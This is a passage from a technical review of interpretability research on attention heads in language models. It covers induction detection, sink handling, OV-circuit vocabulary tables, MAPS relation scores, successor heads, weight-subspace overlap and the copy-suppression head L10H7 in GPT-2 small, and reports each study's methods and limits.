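Those 100 heads seem to be the right ones for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used an automated procedure that cuts connections between a model's components and keeps those that affect the output. They ran it with common words, rare words and words of several frequencies in between. In the four larger models, heads with the usual induction pattern were much more likely than others to be part of the connections kept at every frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with this pattern were. This is good evidence that researchers can use attention patterns to find the heads that matter when the test text matches the task.

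A detector can miss a head if the test text isn't the kind the head responds to. For example, the random-token test missed L0H10, the head in GPT-2 small that attends back to repeated names. For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues classified heads on the task's own inputs, which were lists of unrelated words. Their labels describe what the heads do on those lists and could differ on other text.

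### A count of all the heads in Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Mark Oskin counted twelve attention operations using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Some are defined by distance. The others include induction, copying from an earlier occurrence of the same token, and attending to the matching quotation mark or bracket.

In these results, few heads fit a single label. For the median head, the best operation accounts for only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. Oskin classes one of the 1,024 heads as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Two induction operations together account for 3.4% of the attention outside the sinks, while attention to the current token, the previous token and the tokens up to 64 places back accounts for about half.

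The 3.4% average depends on how often a head has the chance to perform a role, as well as how reliably it performs it, so it isn't directly comparable to the high induction scores that some heads get on random tokens. In a repeated random block, every token in the second half has a useful earlier copy. Most tokens in a novel don't, so an induction head will attend elsewhere for most of the text.

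The size of the categories also affects the result. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and the remaining 674 combined local attention with attention to distant tokens. The heads were the same in both counts, so some were labeled "diffuse" partly because the categories were narrow. But narrow categories are less likely to explain why about four-fifths of the heads stayed mixed after the merger.

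### Heads that mostly attend to a sink

Oskin leaves out attention sinks, which has a large effect because they take 60% of all the attention in Mistral-7B. Sinks also dominated Xu's labels, which were based on each head's strongest pattern. In Pythia 410M and the larger models, at least 70% of heads were labelled first-token heads. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the induction target would get that label, although the 30% may be the part that affects the output.

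Xu's solution was to stop assigning each head to a single class and instead list every head above the cut-off for one role at a time. This recovers many of the heads that the single-class assignment hid. Others still miss the cut-off because so much of their attention goes to the attention sink. Xu suspects that several heads in Pythia 1B with an induction selectivity between 10 and 50 are both first-token heads and induction heads.

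Removing the sinks before scoring, as Oskin did, avoids this but leaves some heads with very little attention to score. In Mistral-7B, a quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks at 22.6% or more of positions, and the label at those positions depends on the remaining 10% or less. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a sink. Oskin counted the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. The last rule might also exclude a character's name that many heads attended to because it was relevant.

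### Matches that are not exact

The induction score counts a match only if the current token is identical to an earlier one. It therefore doesn't match " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence with the split "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, or a word with its synonym, translation or plural. Luger and colleagues note in *HeadVis* (Transformer Circuits Thread) that, for this reason, the score misses looser forms of induction in Claude Haiku 3.5.

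Oskin tried to allow for looser matches. One of his induction operations finds the last occurrence of the same token, and the other compares vectors in the model's middle layers. Each accounts for 1.7% of the attention outside the sinks, so a score based only on tokens would have missed half of the induction attention.

Oskin also studied 16 heads that copy from distant text. Each attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. He compared the occurrence these heads attended to with the one picked by a simple rule, which selects the earlier occurrence where the most preceding tokens also match. The two agreed only about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases, they disagreed and the heads were right, and the occurrence the heads attended to usually had no preceding token in common with the current position. The heads must be using something other than exact matches to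 select an occurrence, and a detector that compares tokens can't show what it is.

### Separating the average from the context

All these scores depend on a pattern the researcher already had in mind. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead start from the head's own average behaviour. They run a large body of text through the model and compute the head's average attention from each vocabulary item to each other one. This average, the corpus mean field, predicts what the head will add at a given token without any information about the particular text. A second version, the context-conditional mean field, predicts what the head will add in one particular text.

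A head's mean-field deviation is the difference between what it adds and the prediction. Adler and colleagues treat this as a measure of how much the head's behaviour depends on the context, and they split it into two parts. One part comes from the head attending to a token more or less than usual. The other comes from what earlier layers have added to that token, which changes the value the head reads.

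Suppose a head at the token "in" usually gives "Japan" 0.2 of its attention and usually reads a value of 4 there, treating the value as a single number for simplicity. The expected write is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. In one text, the head gives "Japan" 0.7 of its attention and reads a value of 5, so the actual write is 3.5 and the deviation is 2.7. One way to split this deviation is to attribute (0.7 − 0.2) × 4 = 2.0 to the unusual attention and 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 0.7 to the unusual value. A score based only on attention would capture the first part but not the second.

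Adler and colleagues tested this idea over the course of training in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, they could replace every head's behaviour with its corpus mean field without raising the model's prediction error on real text. A gap between the model and its averaged version appeared around the time induction did. This makes sense because an induction head's target depends on what came earlier in the same text, which an average over many texts can't capture.

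In trained models, ranking heads by their deviation put heads already known for their role in in-context learning near the top, along with heads that follow positions or content. The ranking needs no templates, so it could turn up roles that nobody has thought of, but a researcher still has to find out what the top heads do. Heads near the bottom can also have roles. Heads that link fixed pairs of words, such as the one that makes "mind" more likely after "keep", do much the same thing in every text, so they would have a small deviation.

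### Attending to a token and using it

Name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the same names but push the logits in opposite directions, so a detector that used only attention would put them in one class. Bayat Makou and colleagues computed a separate copying score from each head's weights but did not use it to assign roles, so their "induction" label describes only a head's attention pattern.

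Oskin tested whether the tokens that heads attend to in Mistral-7B help predict the next token. For each of the five largest operations, he took the 16 heads that carried most of its attention and turned them into simple rules, such as "predict the token that followed the current one in the passage the head attends to". He measured how often each rule matched the model's top prediction when a forecaster based on earlier occurrences in the text did not. He chose the heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half.

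Only the heads that attend to distant content added much. When they were chosen separately on each half of the novels, 13 of the 16 heads were the same, all in layers 15 to 22. Heads that attend to the current token, the previous one or others close by added almost nothing, although they account for far more of the model's attention. Oskin suggests that these local heads gather information that later layers may use. If so, their attention patterns show where the information came from but not how the model uses it.

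## Detecting roles from a head's weights

Name movers and negative name movers differ in their OV circuits, which a researcher can read from the weights without running the model.

### Turning the OV circuit into a table

As a formula, the projection of a head's OV circuit onto the vocabulary is:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Here E is the embedding matrix, U is the unembedding matrix, and W_VO is the OV circuit as before, written for row vectors. The entry of M in row s and column t is the amount the head would add to the logit of t if it gave all its attention to s.

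In the invented example of L5H3, attending to "Japan" produced the vector (4, 0), and the unembedding vector for "yen" was (1, 0), so the entry for "Japan" and "yen" is 4. If "Tokyo" has the unembedding vector (0.9, 0.3), and earlier layers have added nothing to the embeddings, this corner of the table is:

| Token attended to | yen | euro | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4 | −4 | 3.6 |
| pays | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
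| in | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The table doesn't include attention weights. In "Japan pays in", the head gave "Japan" 0.665 of its attention, so it added only 2.66 to the logit of "yen".

The table also shows that L5H3 would raise "Tokyo" almost as much as "yen", which the 200 currency prompts could not reveal. In a table like this, a copying head has large positive entries wherever the row and column are the same token, and a suppressing head has large negative ones there. A head that maps countries to capitals has large positive entries where each country's row meets its capital's column. The copy score that Wang and colleagues computed for name movers tests for the copying pattern, but only for names.

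The model's first MLP layer changes a token's embedding a great deal, so the raw embedding is a poor approximation of what most heads read. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) therefore pass the embeddings through that layer before multiplying, and call the result the effective OV circuit.

### MAPS

A table with billions of entries is too large to read, so a researcher needs a way to choose which entries matter. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva present a method for this called MAPS. It can start from a relation, such as "country to capital", and measure how strongly each head implements it, or start from a head and look for its most prominent roles.

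For the first, they write a list D_R of token pairs that express the relation R, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The relation score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(\mathbf{m}_s)\right]$$

Here m_s is the row for s, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For most relations k is 10, but for copying and name copying it is 1, because a copying head should rank the token itself first. The Llama-3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, often with several versions of one word, so Elhelo and Geva raise these values to 25 and 3 for those models. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%.

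The suppressive variant uses the same pairs but reverses the sign of the row, so it measures how often the capital is among the tokens that the head lowers most.

They scored 20 relations in four categories:

- Algorithmic relations include copying, a word to its first letter, and a year to the next one.
- Knowledge relations include a country to its capital and a product to its maker.
- Linguistic relations include a verb to its past tense and a word to its antonym.
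- The translation relations are English to French and English to Spanish.

The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The embeddings went through the first MLP layer, as in Gould and colleagues, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping that layer worked better.

### What a 15% threshold lets through

For GPT-2's vocabulary, the country-to-capital list has 43 pairs. A head gets the label if it ranks the right capital in the top ten for at least 7 of them (16.3%), while 6 (14.0%) is too few. The best head in GPT-2 xl does this for 42 pairs (98%) and gets the same label. A label from MAPS can therefore mean that the head ranks the right capital in the top ten for about one country in six.

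Seven is still far more than chance would produce, since ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include a given capital about once in 5,000 tries. To check for less obvious biases, Elhelo and Geva replaced every OV matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real ones in that layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

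The top ten can also give a head two labels for one role. Suppose L5H3's row for "Japan" begins with "Japanese", "Tokyo", "Japan" and "yen". That row counts towards both "country to capital" and "country to language". If the rows for other countries are similar, the head gets both labels for what is arguably one role, "country associations". The two labels apply to similar numbers of heads in every model, for example 31 and 30 in Pythia 12B and 26 and 28 in Llama-3.1 70B. These may not be the same heads, but one broad role would produce similar counts.

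Counting heads with relations in more than one of the four categories avoids that problem, because capitals and languages are both in the knowledge category. Heads that span categories make up 38% of labelled heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Elhelo and Geva conclude that heads in smaller models tend to have more relations each. Some combinations are hard to merge into one role. For example, many of the mover heads that copy names in GPT-2 medium also map a year to the next year.

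Llama-3.1 8B doesn't fit the trend, since it is about the size of Pythia 6.9B but has a low share like the 70B model's. Its architecture may be one cause. Groups of heads in Llama-3.1 share their key and value matrices, so half of the OV circuit is the same across a group, and grouped heads often got the same labels. The threshold may also contribute. The best country-to-capital head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 49%, and if scores are lower in general, fewer heads will pass 15% in a second category.

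### Comparing the scores with the running model

If M is accurate, a head that scores well on a relation should produce the right tokens when it attends to the right word. Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's actual output at the last token onto the vocabulary, and computed the relation score again from that output. They correlated the two scores across all the heads in a model. They did this once with each head's attention forced onto the last token and once with its usual attention.

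| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, forced | Llama-3.1 8B, free | Pythia 6.9B, forced | Pythia 6.9B, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The forced condition tests whether a token's embedding resembles what the head reads many layers later, and for most relations it does. The lowest forced correlations in Llama-3.1 8B, 0.44 and 0.46, are for relations that hardly any of its heads implement. The free condition also tests whether the head attends to the word. Elhelo and Geva take the drops in correlation from the forced to the free condition as a sign that some heads switch operation with the context. A head that attended to an attention sink instead of the word would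 also produce a drop, even if it had no second role.

L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when the score is computed from its weights. When the score is computed from the head's output, it depends heavily on the prompt. It is 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 on a prompt that repeats two names as examples and then gives a third, even though the OV circuit is the same for both prompts.

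In the second test, Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of England is". They removed up to 150 heads, or 250 in Llama-3.1 70B, and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
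|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, noun to pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, copying | 250 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 country-to-capital heads did not damage tasks for other relations, so the effect is specific as well as large. This is strong evidence about the group but weaker evidence about each head's label. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B reach 15% on country to capital, so more than half of the 75 would not have received the label. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads that can map nouns to pronouns had no effect on the model's pronouns. Either other parts of the model can do that job, or the model doesn't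 use these heads' mapping on this prompt.

### Roles that nobody listed in advance

Testing a head against a list of relations can detect only the relations that someone thought to include, so the second part of MAPS looks at the tokens that the head changes most. For each token, Elhelo and Geva divide the length of its vector after the OV circuit by its length before. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, list the top five entries in each token's row, and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear".

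Taking the largest entries in M would be easier, but tokens with long embedding vectors would dominate, and many entries might come from one row. In GPT-2 xl, the two methods pick almost entirely different entries.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. L16H11 in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". L22H13 maps medical terms to the related body part, such as "caries" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye". GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers.

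Five graduate students checked 272 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases make up about 17% of the answers checked, so if the sample is typical, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions may be of patterns that aren't there.

This part of MAPS is also poorly suited to finding polysemantic heads. The students had to count a pattern only if it covered at least 20 of the 30 tokens, and GPT-4o had to describe the clearest pattern in a single sentence. A head whose 30 tokens were half countries and half pieces of split words would have no pattern under the students' rule.

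### Successor heads

The best-known role researchers have found in the weights is succession. A successor head attends to a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday" or "January", and raises the logit of the next item, "Tuesday" or "February".

Gould and colleagues tested for this with eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, the short forms of days and months, and the letters A to Z. For each token, they checked whether the next item scored higher in the effective OV circuit than every other item in the same sequence. The successor score is the share of tokens that pass, and a head with a score above one half is a successor head.

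In an invented example, attending to "Monday" adds 9 to the logit of "morning", 6 to "Tuesday", 5 to "Wednesday" and 2 to "Monday". The head passes because the test compares only the days, and "Tuesday" gets the largest increase among them. MAPS has a harder test in this respect, because it compares each target with the whole vocabulary. The result also depends on the mix of tokens. If each item counts once, numbers make up 200 of the 294 tokens, so a head that increments only numbers could pass.

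By this definition, successor heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia 1.4B, L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next head, so the role is concentrated in one head. MAPS, by contrast, usually found a relation spread over many heads to varying degrees.

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer to investigate how one matrix can increment both months and numbers. They found features that track the last digit of an item's position. One of these features is active on "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". L12H0 can use the same feature for all of these because the first MLP layer has already converted each word into a position.

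They tested this by editing the vectors. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head raise "eighth" most among the ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to smaller digits worked much less well, because the head raises items late in a sequence more than early ones, whether or not they come next. The features also failed to steer days and letters, so they are only part of the explanation.

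### What L12H0 does on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues then ran Pythia 1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. For every token, they replaced L12H0's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much worse the prediction became. They took the cases where the head had helped and sorted them by what the head attended to and what came next.

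| Behaviour | When a case counts | Share of the head's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token follows one of the five most-attended tokens in a sequence, such as "15" after "14" | 33% |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most-attended word | 11% |
| Copying | The next token has occurred before and is one of the five most-attended tokens | 11% |
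| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens but doesn't directly follow it | 10% |
| None of these | | 35% |

The shares depend somewhat on what replaces the head's output. The table uses the head's output on another random passage. If the head's average output is used instead, succession rises to 38%, and the cases that fit no category fall to 29%. Either way, the role in the head's name accounts for well under half of its benefit on ordinary text.

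The greater-than cases may not be a separate role. The effective OV circuit shows that attending to "first" raises the logits of "third" and "fourth" as well as "second", and raises them more than those of earlier items. The description "raises later items in a sequence, especially the next one" would cover both behaviours.

Predicting acronyms is harder to fit under the same label. After "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, the head helps the model predict "MT". This behaviour depends on spelling rather than order. The successor score could not have revealed it, because the score compares only items in the same sequence. Gould and colleagues thought L12H0 was the cleanest example of a polysemantic component in a language model at the time. They also point out that the two behaviours can compete. After "the First Limited Corporation,", the next token could be "Second" or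 "FLC".

The label does hold on text that calls for succession. In all 64 collected passages with numbered lists, citations or footnotes, L12H0 contributed more to the correct next number or letter than any other head.

### Measuring how closely two heads are related

The methods so far examine one head at a time, but the weights can also show which heads are able to pass information to each other. In GPT-2 small, each head's query, key, value and output matrices read from or write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. If a later head's query matrix reads from directions that an earlier head writes to, the earlier head can change where the later one attends, as S-inhibition heads do for name movers.

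Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this overlap from the angles between the two sets of directions. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

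$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Two planes in ordinary space that meet at 60° share a line, so θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ = 60°. The kernel is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2. For heads in GPT-2 small, the maximum is 64, and Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for random directions gives an average of 64²/768 ≈ 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Even small differences from 5.3 are therefore unlikely under this random model, but Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that real weights don't match it well enough for formal significance tests.

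An older measure, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the two heads' matrices and divides the norm of the product by the norms of the two matrices. A few strong directions can dominate that score. The projection kernel ignores strength, which makes the overall overlap easier to see but gives a barely used direction the same weight as an important one.

In GPT-2 small, some of the kernel's largest values are for links from L8H10, an S-inhibition head, to the name mover L9H6, and from L4H11, a previous-token head, to induction heads. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of link by patching. But duplicate-token and induction heads overlap little with the keys of S-inhibition heads, so the method misses a step that the IOI circuit depends on.

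To test whether heads with the same role have similar weights, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by the overlap between matrices of the same type, such as two query matrices. A pair with the same label ranked above a pair without a shared label about 81% of the time, compared with 79% when pairs were ranked by composition score. Because pairs with the same label are rare, most pairs near the top of the ranking still had different labels or none.

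Heads can also share a role without sharing directions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small four-layer model into simpler pieces, which typically spanned several heads. They found that the model's previous-token behaviour uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two heads do different things.

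The kernel can suggest which heads to examine, but it doesn't identify their roles by itself. L4H7 in GPT-2 small had strong links to many heads before and after it. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked its attention pattern and called it an "identity head" because it attends mostly to the current token. They gave every head a single label and acknowledge that this is a simplification. For example, L10H7 is labeled a "negative name mover" but also scores highly as an induction head.

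### What the weights leave out

The main strength of a table like M is that it covers every token in the vocabulary, including those that no researcher would think to put in a prompt. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva found 21 name-copying heads besides the three name movers, and only six of the 21 were backup name movers in the IOI circuit. When they forced the heads outside the circuit to attend to a name, those heads copied it about as well as their weights predicted. Tests on the IOI prompts had missed these heads because other heads attend to the names in those prompts.

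The table cannot show when a head will attend to a name. A researcher could build a similar table for the QK circuit, but it would often mislead because the embeddings lack what earlier heads have added, such as the information about preceding tokens that induction heads match.

The same problem affects the OV side in deeper layers. By layer 9, the vector at "John" may record that the name is a repeat, which no row of M includes. M also has no row or column for positions, which are most of what S-inhibition heads pass on, and it cannot capture idioms. Early heads often write information for later layers that may not resemble any word, which probably explains why MAPS finds fewer roles in early layers.

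The method can also handle input words that the tokenizer splits. M has no row for a country whose name takes three tokens, but the model combines them into one vector at the last token. When Elhelo and Geva repeated their correlation test with such words, the results were about as good as before, or better, in 53 of 64 comparisons. In the others, the correlation fell by at most 0.13. The word that the head promotes must still be a single token, or at least begin with a recognisable one.

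Weights also give little evidence about the kind of text on which a head is useful. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, without their embedding or unembedding matrices. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had identified by measurement as a copying head. Claude also had to name the language of the training text, and it answered "English" every time, although Kundu had trained one model on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

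## Following one head through ordinary text

To find out what a head does most of the time, researchers run the model on ordinary text and examine the head wherever it is active. Gould and colleagues did this for the successor head L12H0 and found that succession accounted for only about a third of its benefit. The head with the best evidence for a single role is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads Wang and colleagues called negative name movers.

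### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that L10H7 has one main role across all the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 small. They call it copy suppression and describe it in three steps. For the text "All's fair in love and", the steps are:

1. Components before L10H7 predict a token that has already occurred in the text, in this case "love".
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
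3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more likely.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023), a post about the same work, reports that the model predicts "love and love" when L10H7 is ablated.

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They replaced L10H7's output with its average and looked for where the model's predictions got worse. The 5% of predictions with the largest effect accounted for half of the head's benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met a strict definition of copy suppression. The suppressed token had to be among the model's ten most confident predictions just before L10H7, among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. In one example, the model has just read "Millions of Adobe users picked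 easy-to-guess Adobe" and is about to predict "Adobe" again. L10H7 lowers the logit for "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

Copy suppression also accounts for two behaviors that earlier work labeled separately. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that, like induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, but lower that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. Across several models, heads that did this on repeated random tokens also tended to lower the logit of the correct name on IOI sentences, and L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both measures. In both cases, other heads predict a token that has already occurred, and L10H7 attends to it and lowers its logit. This probably explains why L10H7 also scores highly as an induction head when researchers look only at its attention. On a repeated sequence,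 an induction head would attend to the same token, the one the model is about to copy.

### Evidence from the weights

Most of L10H7's effect on the model's prediction error comes from what it adds directly to the logits, not from its influence on later layers. McDougall and colleagues could therefore describe most of the head's role in terms of vocabulary tokens.

The analysis started with the vocabulary table of the OV circuit, where a suppressing head has large negative entries wherever the row and column are the same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Most of the worst exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "in".

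When L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention on real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases, so the table computed from the weights describes the head's behavior on text fairly well.

Under copy suppression, the head searches for the token the model is about to predict, so the test of the QK circuit used each token's unembedding vector, the direction that raises its logit, as the query. The keys were the first MLP layer's output for each token. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

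When McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with queries that represented the current token instead of the predicted one, the match was much weaker. They wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that L10H7 matches any two similar vectors, as a duplicate-token head does. That could happen because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

Both tests use clean inputs that stand for one token each, so these percentages describe an idealised version of the head.

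### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To measure how much of L10H7 their description covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression and checked how much of the head's effect survived. The procedure restricts the head in two ways:

- It keeps what the head reads from an earlier token only if that token is among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, just before L10H7, considers most likely to come next. It replaces the contributions of all other tokens with averages.
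- It reduces each contribution that remains to its component along the unembedding vector of the attended token, and keeps that component only if it is negative.

In the "love and war" example, the head can still lower "love" but can do nothing else.

The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. Let π be the intact model's probabilities for the next token and π′ the probabilities after an ablation. Then:

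$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \ln\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$$

They computed this for the restricted head and for a head whose direct effect on the logits they had replaced with its average. They averaged each over OpenWebText and combined the two averages:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The invented probabilities below show how this works on one prompt, treating all the other tokens as one.

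| Next token | Intact model | L10H7 replaced by its average | Only copy suppression kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| love | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

The share of the effect explained is 1 − 0.008/0.083, or about 90%. Over the whole sample of real text, McDougall and colleagues got 76.9%. Places where the head has a large effect count most toward that figure, because they averaged before dividing. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

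### What the 76.9% leaves out

The result depends on what one measures and how tightly one defines the mechanism. McDougall and colleagues report several alternatives:

| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the restriction on what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Only the restriction on which tokens it reads from | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions, average change in prediction error | 82% |
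| Both restrictions, change in prediction error regardless of sign | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a learned adjustment for each token | 61% |

The 95.2% is less impressive than it looks because the filter is lenient. In a 1,000-token passage, it leaves up to 50 tokens for the head to read from.

Restricting what the head writes removes more of its effect, probably in part because L10H7 suppresses related words as well as exact copies. On real text, the attended token was often among the ten most suppressed tokens without being the top one. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of the attended one. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", it suppresses "prison" most, and when it attends to "keley", the second piece of a split "Berkeley", it suppresses the whole word most. McDougall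 and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may describe the role better.

The 45% comes from counting every change in the prediction error, whether the head helped or hurt. L10H7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it, and copy suppression accounts for the small changes much less well than for the large ones. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head changes the logit of an unlikely word that turns out to be correct, the prediction error changes noticeably but the KL divergence hardly does.

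A score of 76.9% is also less distinctive than it would be if other heads scored near zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%.

The most serious gap is in explaining why L10H7 attends where it does. The ablation with both restrictions keeps the head's real attention weights and only checks that the attended tokens were likely predictions. A stricter test, which recomputed the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the query that represents a prediction of that token, recovered 25% of the effect. The rest of the query clearly matters too, but the researchers don't know what it represents.

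Adding related words to the query and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the result to 61%. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the predictions were still far from the original ones, and in 39 of those the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think that most such failures are copy suppression that the test missed, not a second role. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show it directly.

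In their post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that for a long time they believed the predicted token was the main input to the query, because all their experiments until then had suggested this. They also describe developing the ablation by looking for cases that seemed to be copy suppression but that it missed, and repeatedly changing the procedure until it caught them. This is a reasonable way to work out a precise rule, but it means that the 76.9% comes from a definition they had adjusted to fit the head.

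It is also unclear why the model has a head for copy suppression. L10H7 may keep the model from being too confident, or correct earlier heads that copy too readily. Or it may compensate for the shared embedding and unembedding matrix, which tends to make the model repeat the current token. However, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

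They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, where their QK test identified two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer on IOI sentences. In larger models, they found no head as clean as L10H7. Copy suppression also explains part of GPT-2 small's self-repair, since L10H7 has less to suppress when an earlier copying head is missing.

*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) later studied a different question, but its results support the general role. It examined what happens when a text contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Some heads push the model back towards "Paris". They could do this by recognising that "Rome" is false, or by suppressing whatever the text makes the model likely to repeat. The results favour the second explanation, because strengthening these heads can also suppress correct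 facts. The paper also found that heads behave differently across subject areas, especially in larger models, so a general rule may apply unevenly.

### Several behaviours in L1H4

The same kind of study can give the opposite result. Researchers first noticed L1H4, a head in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers, while tracing how the model completes the documentation inside Python functions. The head acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attended to the last few tokens in another.

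They then sampled 5,000 prompts from the web text and code in the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of the attention pattern, one per position. They defined a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one of them only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention.

This rule is strict. If L1H4 gives 0.97 of its attention to the previous two tokens, the row counts as "previous". If it gives 0.60 to those tokens and 0.30 to a token on a line with deeper indentation, the row counts as "unknown", although someone looking at it would see two behaviours.

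The most common class was attention to a few previous tokens. The next most common were rows where the head was inactive, with its attention on the markers at the start or end of the text, and rows that the rule couldn't classify. The unclassified share was very large for some tokens, for example about 87% when the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces.

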